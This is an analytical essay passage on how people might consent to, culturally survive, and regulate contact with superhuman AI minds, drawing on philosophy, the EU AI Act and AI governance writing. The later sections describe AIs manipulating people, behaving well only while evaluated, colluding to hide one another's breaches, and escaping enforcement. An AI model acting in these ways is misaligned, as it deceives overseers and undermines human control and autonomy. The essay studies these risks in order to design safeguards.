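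Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a young Russian in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. To guard against this, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

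If he begged for cigarettes that he had once asked her to withhold, she could refuse because addiction was clouding his judgement. But nothing is clouding his judgement about the land, and most people think that someone of sound mind can release others from their promises to him. Parfit suggests that she might still feel bound, because she made the promise to the young man and sees her husband as only that man's "later self". On Parfit's view, what matters in remaining the same person is mostly connections of memory, character and intention, which can weaken by degrees.

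If contact changed the biologist enough, a permanent waiver would bind a later self who had never agreed to it. Like the Russian, she could also make her husband promise, before the waiver began, to restore her guardian if she ever stopped caring about their children, even if she told him not to.

But this reasoning also gives people power over later selves who may have learned something. The Russian might have changed his mind after finding that the peasants wanted something else. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the example is more complex than Parfit thought, and that people might find his view much harder to live by than he allows.

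The philosopher C. L. Ten raises another problem in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*. Some writers argue that a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may harm another person, a later self who regrets it. But a rider who dies has no later self, so the theory would give the state a reason to prevent lesser injuries but not death. It would also offer no protection against contact that destroyed someone's ability to form new values, because no later self would emerge to regret it.

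### Consent that somebody has arranged

Feinberg's defence of choice applies only to voluntary choices, so he needed a way to identify them. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he describes a man about to chop off his own hand. A policeman may stop him by force, because hardly anyone would freely choose to do that. A tribunal then decides whether the choice is really his by checking that he is calm, competent and free. If he is, he may go ahead, even if the choice is unwise.

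Feinberg also discusses a patient who wants a harmful drug because he thinks the pleasure is worth the risk. If the drug is about as dangerous as smoking, the state may warn him and make the drug harder to get, but shouldn't ban it. The biologist resembles this patient if she still wants contact while understanding that it may change her religion or politics.

The tribunal would look for ignorance, pressure, excitement or impaired reasoning. A superhuman mind could persuade the biologist to waive the protections without causing any of these. Over six months of filtered conversations, it could occasionally mention, truthfully, how much more it could explain without the guardian, and she would reach the tribunal calm, well informed and certain of her decision.

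Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent doesn't reliably protect AIs, even those as capable as a human adult. For example, if there is demand for compliant workers, an unusually compliant AI could copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited underclass. Humans can't copy themselves, but a superhuman mind could search a large population for the people most likely to waive their protections and approach them first.

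Bostrom and Shulman also say we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. By similar reasoning, the law could end a waiver that was clearly ruining the biologist's life, even if she wanted to continue. Feinberg would object if her choice were still voluntary.

A simpler precaution would be to forbid superhuman minds from suggesting, requesting or rewarding waivers. The biologist might still notice what she was missing, but inspectors could search the records for any attempt to recruit her.

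### Possible procedures

People could decide before any contact with superhuman minds, when those minds could not have shaped their wishes. But if Paul is right, they would then know least about what they were choosing. And in a country where superhuman minds ran the schools and hospitals, hardly any adult could decide free of their influence. An early decision would work better as a list of warning signs. The biologist could write down what she would be horrified to lose, such as her affection for her family, and others could later check whether she had lost any of it.

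A waiting period would prevent people from waiving the protections in a moment of grief or excitement. It might also let some persuasion wear off. In the British experiments on political opinions, most of the effect was gone within ten months. Those effects came from single conversations with strangers, so the influence of a trusted companion might last much longer. The biologist would also have to avoid superhuman minds during the wait, since they could renew the effect.

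Partial waivers would let people give up only the protections that were in their way. The biologist could receive unfiltered explanations of cell chemistry but keep her guardian for politics and religion. These limits wouldn't fully work, because a friend's values can show in how it talks about cells. She could also keep the ban on deceit, which would hardly hinder her research. People would struggle to give informed consent to lies without knowing what they were.

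Waivers could also expire. Ten thinks the law could enforce even a kind of "slavery" contract if it came up for renewal often and limited what the master could demand without fresh consent. Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's similar proposal that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time. The biologist might waive her protections for a year, after which her guardian would return for six months before she could renew, unless her case was urgent. Without the gap, she would decide on each renewal while still under the influence of the mind she was deciding about.

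When a person asks to waive her protections, an independent guardian could review the request. It could compare her reasons with what she had written earlier and look for signs that someone had steered her. Her own guardian should not do the review, because it might have a reason to keep its job. A few people who know her well could join the review, since they might notice a change that no record shows.

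An earlier self could also have a veto. Bostrom and Shulman propose this for digital minds, which can save copies of themselves. Humans would have only advance directives, which are instructions people write for a time when others may no longer trust their judgement. Unlike a saved copy, a directive can't question the later self or reconsider. Someone like the Russian's wife could interpret the directive, though she might also have changed.

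Even a saved copy could judge badly, because it would lack the experience it was judging. For example, a person's bigoted earlier self might veto the loss of the bigotry. A veto that restored the protections for a time would therefore be safer than a permanent one. If the biologist still wanted contact after six months away from the superhuman mind, her present wishes would count for more.

These procedures would work best together. Short, partial waivers with real breaks between them would give the biologist most of what she wants and follow Bostrom and Shulman's advice to avoid permanent choices early on. But a change that lasted through every break could still be the result of manipulation. The procedures also depend on someone enforcing the breaks even when the biologist begs them not to.

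### People who do not waive

The biologist's husband might keep his own guardian and still hear the superhuman mind's opinions from her every evening. If one person in a hundred waived the protections and each regularly talked with 20 people who hadn't, the minds could reach up to a fifth of the population through them. Missionaries in Ghana similarly depended on converts to reach other people.

Saunders argues in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle* that Mill should have allowed intervention only to prevent harm that people haven't consented to, whoever suffers it. On this principle, the biologist can accept risks for herself but not for her husband. But hearing a wife's sincere opinions is not normally a harm, and forbidding her to express them would be oppressive. The law could instead forbid the superhuman mind to coach her or use her to influence others.

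The law could be stricter with people in power. Feinberg endorsed Mill's view that the law should not punish people just for being drunk, but should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty. Similarly, the law could require a judge who waived the protections to stop hearing cases, at least for a time.

Waivers could also make the protections expensive for people who keep them. Feinberg describes a city that charges only the users of its park. The richest tenth drop out, costs rise for everyone else, and more people leave until the park becomes very expensive or closes. The same could happen to guardians if users shared the cost of developing them. If half the users left and the total cost stayed the same, the rest would each pay twice as much.

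Competition would add to the pressure. If most biologists worked directly with superhuman minds, one who refused might never get another job. The law could forbid employers from requiring waivers, and there is a precedent for distrusting consent given under such pressure. The Victorian Web recounts the case of an air hostess who had broken her company's rules and agreed in writing to a caning, to avoid dismissal or the loss of her flying pay. A court convicted the manager of assault anyway. But an employer who never mentioned waivers could still favour people who had signed them, by hiring whoever did the best research.

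Ten also cites the legal ban on duelling, which gave unwilling duellists an honourable excuse not to fight. A limit on waivers might similarly help people who would rather keep their protections but would be at a disadvantage if they were the only ones who did. Feinberg accepted compulsory schemes when losing a shared good would seriously harm those who wanted it, so even a defender of free choice could accept some limits for the sake of people who want the protections. Those limits would have to be no stricter than that purpose required. For instance, the state could fund guardians from taxes and still let people switch them off.

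### Who decides for children?

Children can't give the kind of consent that Feinberg relied on, and he didn't think parents could simply give it for them. He held that parents must keep as many of a child's central life options open as possible until the child can choose as an adult. A parent who removed a six-year-old's protections might close some of those options before the child knew they existed. But a parent who forbade all contact with superhuman minds could close others, if most good schools and jobs required some experience with them.

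Mill complained that people treat children almost as literal parts of their parents. He wanted the state to make parents educate their children but not to run most of the schools, because he feared that a general state education would make everyone alike. A single superhuman tutor could make children alike more thoroughly than any ministry could. Mill suggested that public examinations on religion should test only whether pupils know what people believe and on what grounds, not whether they agree. Digital tutors could follow the same rule and explain the biologist's old faith and her new doubts without promoting either.

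Parents could therefore choose among protected tutors but not waive the protections. Teenagers could gain more say as they grew older, and their first waivers as adults could expire especially soon. Ten warns that much more experienced adults are likely to exploit children who are free to enter any relationship. A superhuman mind might have a similar advantage over the biologist, but unlike a child, she has settled values she can use to judge what it tells her.

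Her children will still hear her new opinions at home. Taking them away from her to prevent this would repeat the worst of Canada's policy. The law could more reasonably stop the superhuman mind from addressing them through her, and leave her to raise them as other parents do.

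## Who decides how a human culture may change after contact?

The biologist can waive protections only for herself, but a culture changes through the choices of everyone in it. In the valley whose religion formed around a deadly fever, each family that took the cure decided for itself, and together those decisions emptied the temples. A priest might object that the valley should have decided as a whole. Political philosophers have long debated similar claims by French-speaking Quebecers, Indigenous peoples and other minorities.

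### Does a culture have a claim of its own?

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka wants states to protect minority cultures for the sake of the people in them. Tremblay, in *The Canadian School of Thought*, quotes him defining a culture as, roughly, a community that lasts for generations and has its own territory, language, history and institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), Kymlicka calls cultures "contexts of choice" because they give people options that make sense to them. A girl in the valley can hope to become a priest, or rebel against the priests, because she grew up in a place where both meant something. Her culture also gives her a sense of belonging that she doesn't have to earn.

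Because nobody chooses the culture they are born into, Kymlicka thinks it unfair that minorities must struggle to keep theirs while the majority keeps its own without effort. He reserves the strongest protection, self-government, for peoples whom a larger state absorbed by force, and gives immigrants less because they chose to move. Humans living among superhuman minds would be more like the absorbed peoples, since most would have had no say in the decision to build those minds.

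Charles Taylor, another Canadian philosopher, goes further and regards the French language in Quebec as a good that belongs to the whole community. In his view, the government may therefore try to ensure that future generations still identify as French speakers. This comes closer to giving the culture a claim of its own, because it takes into account people who don't exist yet and can't say which language they want.

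In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, Jeremy Waldron doubts that there are separate cultures to protect. War, trade, empire and migration have always mixed them, and people can build good lives from many sources. Americans draw on the Bible, Roman myths and the Grimms' fairy tales, which never belonged to a single culture. On this view, people need cultural materials, but no particular culture has a right to survive. Officials who try to preserve one may favour a supposedly pure version and leave it less able to adapt. He also warns that communal loyalties consist as much of old hatreds as of old traditions.

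Kymlicka replies that borrowed ideas become meaningful only when they enter a society's shared language and practices. Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, finds this unconvincing, because people with very little in common still understand one another. Kymlicka wants members of a culture to be able to continue it for as long as they wish, but he doesn't want to freeze it. Jeffers (2015), in *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, defends people who keep up traditions so that their group will continue to exist, and thinks this can even be a duty when they are resisting colonialism or racism.

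Waldron is right that cultures normally mix, but superhuman minds could end this. Human cultures have usually borrowed from each other and changed what they borrowed. If every society took its stories, schooling and advice from the same few minds, societies would soon have little left to borrow from one another. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* argues that people can fully evaluate their values only by comparing them with those of other cultures. That is a reason both to allow contact and to keep several human cultures going.

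### The right to self-determination

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, gives rights to peoples as well as to individuals. Article 3 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination, including the freedom to pursue their own cultural development. Article 8 gives Indigenous peoples and individuals a right not to suffer forced assimilation or the destruction of their culture. Article 14 gives Indigenous peoples the right to run their own schools in their own languages. Under Article 19, states must consult them to obtain their "free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws that may affect them.

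The Declaration isn't a binding treaty. Canada, whose residential schools did much of what Article 8 condemns, was one of four countries that voted against it. Canada later changed its position.

A superhuman mind that took children from their parents or banned a festival would clearly violate these rights. The rights apply less clearly to the valley, because the neighbours forced nobody to take the cure. Self-determination also includes the freedom to adopt outsiders' ways, so a people that decides for itself to give up its festival has exercised that right. The Declaration therefore protects a people's power to decide more than it protects any particular custom.

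### Keeping control instead of keeping customs

Patten tries to specify what a people would have to keep for its culture to survive. If certain beliefs and practices define a culture, hardly any group has one, because members disagree and change their minds. Protecting those beliefs would also mean putting pressure on dissenters. But if no belief or practice is essential, it is hard to tell whether a culture has disappeared or merely changed.

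Patten argues that a culture continues as long as its members control how the next generation grows up. They have this control if they are the majority, and hold the positions of authority, in the families, schools, workplaces and media that shape the young. The culture continues even if the young then reject everything they were taught. French-speaking Quebec, for example, changed its main values in the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, but its culture survived because French-speaking Quebecers still raised the next generation.

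In the valley, a test of customs and a test of control could give opposite results.

| Forty years after the cure | Old customs survive | Valley people control upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| Valley parents and teachers raise children who give up the religion | No | Yes |
| Digital tutors raise the children and teach them every rite perfectly | Yes | No |
| Valley teachers read out lessons that a superhuman mind wrote | Depends on the lessons | In name only |

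Most people would probably find the second case more disturbing than the first, which supports Patten. The third is the hardest for his account, because the valley's people would pass his test by teaching every class and holding every post, even though they had stopped deciding what to teach. A law based on control would also have to cover where the teachers got their lessons.

In *Maîtres Chez Nous* (2013), William James Booth objects that Patten's account implicitly depends on what it was meant to avoid, because one must already know who belongs to a culture to know whether its members are in control. In *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values* (2013), Patten replies that upbringing settles who belongs. A Somali family that moves to the United States becomes American through its schools, jobs and television, even if nobody thought of the family as American before.

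If upbringing is enough for membership, as that reply suggests, a digital mind that valley people had raised from its first day could count as a member of their culture. It could then raise the next generation, and the culture would continue by Patten's test. That test wouldn't keep humans in charge, so people who want that would have to write it into the law separately.

Booth also points out that a small authoritarian elite could control how everyone else grows up. Patten accepts that a culture could continue this way and argues that people raised in an illiberal culture can still have good reasons to value parts of it.

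### Letting AIs compete while people think

Even a people that controls its own schools may feel forced to change. If its neighbors let superhuman minds run everything and grow rich, it may have to copy them or become poor and powerless. Paul Christiano calls his proposal for removing this pressure "decoupling deliberation from competition."

By deliberation he means working out what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, pushes communities to adopt whatever beliefs help them win and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. People could avoid this by agreeing to stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt any economic development that might give someone an advantage later.

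Christiano's alternative is to let AIs compete on people's behalf. The valley's AI would earn money, protect the valley and build influence. Meanwhile, the valley's people could spend years arguing about what their religion means without the fever, then tell the AI how to use what it had gained. Christiano imagines many people living recognisable lives during this time, changing their norms gradually and raising new generations.

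Christiano admitted that persuasion doesn't fit cleanly on either side. People need to hear good arguments from those who believe them, and they stay sane partly by talking to others. But the same conversations let people mislead each other or play on each other's fears. Two communities could deliberate apart, but they would then stop learning from each other. Either might also decide while apart to manipulate the other, which would make it risky to start talking again. They could instead agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation. He wasn't sure there was any clean solution.

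Deliberation may also be too slow. Christiano envisaged humans deliberating for at least ten years, perhaps a generation, but conceded that this might be unrealistic. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience 10,000 years while the valley deliberated for ten. By then everyone would know which side had become more powerful. Both sides might promise to respect each other while neither knows who will win, but the winner would have less reason to make that promise afterwards. This favours at least a minimal agreement before contact goes far.

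### Would a sheltered culture go wrong?

Wei Dai questioned whether people can deliberate well without competition. In his view, modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to match their rivals' standard of living. A society without such pressure might slowly lose those standards, and nobody knows how to prevent this.

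Dai suggested that people choose beliefs partly to show which group they belong to, much as they choose clothes, so standards of reasoning can change as aimlessly as fashions. He also suggested that new technology can disrupt good habits without anyone intending it, as he thought cable news and social media had done. He had watched people close to him become certain that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen, and could not talk them out of it.

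Christiano shared some of this worry. He mentioned a community whose bad habits of thought lead it to insane conclusions about how to use its wealth. Normally it would lose out to people with more accurate views, but decoupling would protect its wealth whatever it believed. Still, he saw little evidence that societies go backwards permanently, and noted that threats of violence and insecure property seemed essential to many cases of decline. Dai's examples show that people can hold false beliefs for some time, but they don't show that a society would do so for centuries.

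In this exchange, Dai guessed that bad deliberation would lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano estimated that avoidable failures would lose a tenth, and that failures even the wisest people alive today could not avoid would lose another tenth.

Christiano's personal guess was that competition might halve the avoidable failures but would do little about most of the others, which would make it worth roughly 5% of the future's value. However, competition rewards beliefs for winning rather than for being true or good. Canada could impose its schools on Indigenous children because it was stronger, and its strength is no evidence that its ideas about raising children were better.

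The economist Robin Hanson thinks human culture has already begun to drift. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures stay "adaptive", meaning able to last and spread, only if there are many of them and the failures disappear faster than new mistakes accumulate. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease destroyed those that went wrong, and neighbouring cultures replaced them. Today a single elite culture dominates the world, its heroes are activists who want to change it, and cultures hardly ever die.

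Hanson considers falling birth rates the clearest sign of trouble. If trends continue, he expects small, inward-looking religious groups such as the Amish to dominate the world in a few centuries. The Amish have been doubling about every twenty years, a rate that would make a group about 33,000 times larger in 300 years.

But a culture that is good at surviving can still be bad to live in. Hanson replies that a culture that dies out can't achieve anything else its members want. This is true, but if the people of a valley survived by giving up everything they cared about, they would not have achieved what they wanted either.

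In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson expects competition to push digital minds' wages down to what they need to survive, unless regulation prevents it, so their cultures would again face strong pressure to adapt. Strict human control might prolong the drift by stopping them from forming cultures of their own. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people will let capitalism shape AI cultures. A reader objected that the most obvious adaptation would be for AIs to cut humans out, which might save civilisation from drift but wouldn't help the valley.

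A milder kind of competition would suit human cultures better. Hanson lists splitting the world into many small, different groups as one possible remedy, though he thinks it would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. Christiano suggests that countries could compete at being good places to live. These ideas support protecting many human cultures separately while letting them watch and copy one another. If the valley's schools declined, parents could see that schools elsewhere were doing better, and people could correct the mistake without having to outdo a superhuman mind.

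### When AIs make most of the culture

A people could also lose control of its culture even if no rival took it and the people never decided to give it up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this "gradual disempowerment". They argue that the economy, culture and governments have served human interests partly because they depended on human work and thought. As AIs replace both, these systems become less tied to human interests, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

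Humans used to write the songs, pass them on and decide which were worth singing. A song nobody liked disappeared. AI now recommends much of what people see and produces some of it. If AI created most of what people read and hear and also chose who saw it, human taste would have much less effect on what survived.

In a language with fifty thousand speakers, human authors might publish thirty books a year, while a superhuman mind could write thirty thousand. Even if the new books were excellent and respected local customs, children would learn what a good life looks like mostly from an author who had never lived as a member of their community, and few young people would bother to become writers. The language would survive, but its speakers would no longer shape most of what their children read.

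Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent humans from gradually losing power, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while humans lose power. People who noticed the loss might slow the technology down or refuse to buy its products. Readers might pay more for books by people they know, as some already do for handmade furniture. But the same technology could give governments great influence over culture, making such resistance harder to organise.

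Counting would at least show how far the process had gone. A community could publish each year what share of its children's books, lessons and songs came from humans, and decide in advance what figure would worry it. It would also need to count what people read, since human books have little influence if nobody opens them.

### Who speaks for the valley?

The valley's priests, nurses, doubters and parents would want different things, although the valley has so far appeared to have one opinion. Group leaders often exaggerate how united their people are because this strengthens their case with outsiders. If the superhuman neighbours asked the high priest what the valley wanted, they would probably hear that everyone wanted to keep the faith.

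Kymlicka tries to protect dissenters by separating two kinds of group rights. External protections limit what outsiders may do to the group, and internal restrictions limit what its own members may do. He supports only the external kind. Feminist critics reply that granting external protections can mean allowing internal restrictions. For instance, respecting a Native community's self-government may mean accepting a rule like the Pueblo's, which excludes the children of women who marry outside the group.

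Superhuman minds would make external protections even harder to separate from internal restrictions. Suppose a law forbids the neighbours to discuss religion with anyone in the valley. It looks like an external protection because it restricts only outsiders, but a young woman who doubts the faith and has nobody else to ask would experience it as an internal restriction. Letting individuals waive the protection would help her, provided the priests couldn't find out.

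Chandran Kukathas would leave such groups alone. He thinks only individuals have rights, including the right to leave, and that states should be indifferent to how groups live. He accepts that this would mean tolerating communities that leave children unschooled or deny them ordinary medical care. Such tolerance goes too far in the valley, where a child with the fever can't leave.

Outside pressure can also strengthen the customs it targets. The political theorist Cécile Laborde found that the French ban on headscarves in state schools encouraged some Muslim parents to move their daughters to religious schools, where the girls heard fewer different views. If the neighbours punished the priests for mistreating doubters, other families might rally behind the priests.

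Some democratic theorists would begin by asking the people a custom affects most, and would give women's voices special weight when the custom governs women. In the valley, this would mean hearing from the nurses, the sick and the doubters as well as the priests. The superhuman neighbours would have to stay out of the argument, however, because speeches they wrote for a dissenter or a priest might soon turn a minority view into the majority view. The law would have to deny such help to both sides.

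### Voting on contact

The valley could vote on how much contact to allow, but the vote would have difficulty meeting the Declaration's standard of "free, prior and informed consent". As with individual waivers, an early vote would be free but poorly informed, while a vote after ten years of contact would be informed but not free.

Even brief contact could decide the result. In the British experiments, 48% of people who opposed a proposal supported it after one conversation with an AI. If 40% of the valley began in favour of letting the neighbours run the schools, and everyone else had one equally effective conversation, support would rise to about 69%. Most of that shift might fade within a year, but by then the neighbours would already be running the schools.

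The valley could therefore ban the neighbours from campaigning and require a waiting period like the one for waivers, with the neighbours silent on the subject for several months before the vote. People could also agree on the voting rules before contact begins, when nobody knows which rules will favour which side.

Repeated votes would let people correct mistakes, but they would protect the valley less than they seem to. Support for contact might rise at every vote because contact is good or because the neighbours are persuasive, and the results alone can't show which. A "yes" vote also changes the people who will vote next time more than a "no" vote does. It would be reasonable to require a larger majority for steps that are hard to undo, such as closing the human schools, than for a trial in one village.

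Some decisions should not go to a vote. A majority may decide what language the schools use or who runs the courts, because people have to share these. The majority should not be able to keep medicine from a sick woman who wants it, even if her recovery would weaken the religion. The priests would lose some control over how the valley changes, but they could still hold the festival and try to persuade her to come.

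## Who could enforce such rules against stronger minds?

A ban on campaigning by the valley's superhuman neighbours would have little effect if nobody could enforce it. So far, legislators have dealt only with weaker AIs. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Union's AI Act was the first law to prohibit particular uses of AI. One of its prohibitions covers manipulation.

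### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act applies only when four conditions are all met. The table applies each condition to the mind that exaggerates the danger of floods to win a woman's vote for a dam. It follows the explanation in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025).

| Condition | What it requires | The exaggerated warning |
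|---|---|---|
| Supply or use | Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use | Met if a company supplies the mind or a campaign uses it |
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Met |
| Distorted behaviour | The technique aims to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or has that effect, and they decide differently | Met if the warning changes her vote |
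| Significant harm | The decision seriously harms someone, or is reasonably likely to | Probably not met |

Subliminal techniques work outside awareness, such as flashing images too quickly for people to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or personal weaknesses, and the ban can cover them even if people know about the influence but can't resist it. Nobody has to intend the manipulation for the ban to apply, since an AI might learn to manipulate from its training data or from being rewarded for it. But the ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions.

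The condition about behaviour brings back the baseline problem, since people must make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission makes this easier to show by letting a regulator ask whether the technique was likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the target group, and look at particular individuals when the messages were personalised. But the ban doesn't apply if someone's beliefs change and they never act on the new beliefs.

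Harm is the hardest condition to meet. The Commission mainly means physical, psychological and financial harm, and regulators should consider how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. But the effect on individuals must still be significant, so a mind that changed half a million votes without seriously harming anyone might not meet the condition. A farmer whose land the dam floods could argue that he was harmed, if he could link the flooding to the messages. The valley's priests would find it harder to argue that an empty temple is the right kind of harm.

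The ban also doesn't cover lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information they can evaluate. The adviser that talked a woman out of her religion would probably count as lawful persuasion if it told her what it was trying to do. A separate ban protects people whose age, disability or poverty makes them vulnerable. It applies even without an impaired decision but still requires significant harm, so it wouldn't stop a tutor from passing on its idea of fair play.

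In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) doubts that the law will prevent the harm chatbots could do over months of seemingly insignificant conversations, even though the law covers harm that accumulates.

### Enforcement so far

The ban has applied since February 2025, but enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most others. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

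The European Commission's May review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), found few concrete cases by which to judge the bans, and countries were still choosing their enforcement authorities. The Commission plans to watch AI companions and addictive design closely. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

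The EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to makers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Makers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about their duties, which include addressing the risk of harmful manipulation. In October, Euronews reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). It was unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from testing, because it exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions.

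Legislators can extend the list of bans. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes one addition, a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. An inspector can often recognise such an image by looking at it, but a manipulative message may be worded exactly like an honest one.

### What developers ask of their models

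Companies also write rules for their own models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate appeals to emotion, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. It also asks Claude to protect people's epistemic autonomy by offering balanced perspectives, being wary of promoting its own views and encouraging independent thinking. Part of Anthropic's reasoning is that a model that talks with huge numbers of people could sway a society far more than one person with the same habits.

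This leaves a lot to Claude's judgement, including what counts as balance and whether someone would, on reflection, endorse relying on Claude as they do. Manipulation is also not among the constitution's few absolute prohibitions, although Anthropic treats honesty as nearly absolute.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Within limits OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value. Instructions are usually the best guide to that, but the model must judge when they aren't. If a lonely man tells his AI companion to keep him talking every evening, the companion has to decide whether obeying would respect his agency or erode it.

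A superhuman mind would settle such questions by its own judgement, and people might not be able to tell whether it had judged well.

### When the regulator is weaker

European regulators can still understand much of what they regulate, but people might not notice a breach by a superhuman mind. The Commission gives the example of an AI that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the evaluation ends, and then goes back to what it was doing. The law may forbid this, but an AI that was good enough at it would leave no evidence for regulators to find. The AI Office also has a tool for whistleblowers inside AI companies. A company staffed mostly by digital minds might have no human employee who understood enough to use it.

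Even if people suspected a breach, they would have to prove a plausible link between the technique, the decision and the harm. The EU has a panel of 60 independent experts to advise on such questions. If the suspect were a superhuman mind, the experts might need a second superhuman mind to explain the evidence, and they would have to decide whether to believe its explanation.

Punishment would be difficult too. If regulators caught only one breach in fifty, a fine of 7% of turnover would mean an expected loss of 0.14% of turnover per breach. The EU can also bar companies from its market, but barring the minds that run the valley's clinics would mostly harm the patients. The Act's duties fall on those who supply or use AI, so if a digital mind worked for nobody, regulators might have no one to fine.

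Bostrom and Shulman add that the threat of personal punishment won't deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. They suggest aiming sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created the group. But a group spread across many countries could withstand action by any one country.

These problems matter less if most superhuman minds want to obey the rules. People would still need protection from those that don't, and from obedient minds that read a vague rule in their own favour.

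### Building restraint in early

One remedy is to give digital minds suitable values while humans can still examine and correct them. A mind that disliked manipulating people would avoid doing so even when no one could inspect its behavior. Bostrom and Shulman think designing an AI's motives is not generally wrong. Developers could also run many copies with the same goals and collect a lot of data on how they behave.

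However, the copies would share every mistake. If the designers forgot that flattery can be manipulative, every copy might flatter people. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests before release may already miss dangerous abilities.

Competition could also undo the restraint that designers build into digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman expect that, without regulation, whatever reproduces fastest in the short run will override the values of governments and voters. Suppose one digital mind in a million lacks this restraint, and its persuasiveness attracts so many customers that its copies double every month relative to the rest. After 20 months, they would be about half of all digital minds. Built-in restraint would therefore have to be combined with limits on who may create minds and what motives those minds may have.

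### Minds that police one another

Christiano argues that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as composing it. If so, the best inspector of a superhuman mind would be another superhuman mind. Rival minds would have a reason to report breaches, because a mind that cheats could take customers and influence from them.

Using several minds as inspectors works only if they differ from one another. If five minds each catch half of all breaches and their failures are independent, only one breach in 32 will escape them all. Five copies of the same mind would all miss the same half.

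The inspectors might also collude. Bostrom and Shulman note that companies able to coordinate more easily could form cartels and resist the wider cooperation needed to regulate them. Superhuman minds could likewise agree to overlook one another's breaches. They might do so without a secret deal if they all came to think that humans would be better off with some steering.

Humans could reward minds for reporting breaches if they could check the reports. For example, a list of the voters who never heard about the flooded farmland would be fairly easy to check. But rewards might encourage false accusations, and minds would have little reason to report a breach too subtle for any human to confirm.

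### Two ways to trust a treaty bot

Bostrom and Shulman think that treaty bots, AIs that enforce agreements, could handle deals that depend on subjective judgement better than ordinary contracts do. A ban on manipulation would depend on such judgement. They expect that, for many purposes, the bot would need to be at least as capable as a human.

Two sides that distrust each other could build the bot together and make it transparent to both. This fails if either side can hide a flaw from the other. Humans working with superhuman minds would face this problem, because they might understand every part their partners explained and still miss a weakness that only appears when the parts work together.

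In the method suggested earlier for the privacy inspector, the weaker side builds the bot and the stronger side checks it. This fails if humans can't build a bot that is capable enough. A bot of roughly human ability could catch a mind that used a forbidden channel or broke a campaign ban, but it would do much worse at judging whether six true statements about religion were a fair selection.

The stronger side could also find a weakness during the inspection, say nothing and accept the bot. Humans could reduce this risk by asking several rival minds to inspect the bot and paying them for each flaw they found, although these minds might also collude.

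Bostrom and Shulman observe that a group can more easily trust an enforcement bot for internal use, because the group may have confidence in everyone who developed it. This suggests that humans should build their own bot early, before they depend on superhuman minds for the engineering. But each year an early bot would fall further behind the minds it monitored, and humans would have to decide again whether to trust it after each upgrade.

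The bot would also need some power over the minds it judged. Those minds could deposit money or computing capacity, which the bot would give to others if the depositors broke the agreement. This might deter even selfless minds, which would still need resources for their goals.

A bot that worked perfectly would also be dangerous, because it would keep enforcing a bad treaty. Bostrom and Shulman point out that exact copies of a committed enforcer could uphold minority rights indefinitely, but could also uphold tyranny. An early definition of manipulation will probably contain mistakes, so the treaty should expire unless both sides renew it. Negotiating the renewal would give superhuman minds a chance to talk humans into worse terms, so the old terms should stay in force for a time if the two sides can't agree.

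### Why would they keep complying?

Superhuman minds that could defeat any enforcer humans built would need reasons of their own to keep the rules. The most obvious reason is caring about people, but that doesn't guarantee respect for their independence. A mind that wanted humans to be healthy and peaceful might see a little manipulation as kindness. It would also have to value people's freedom to reach their own conclusions, including bad ones.

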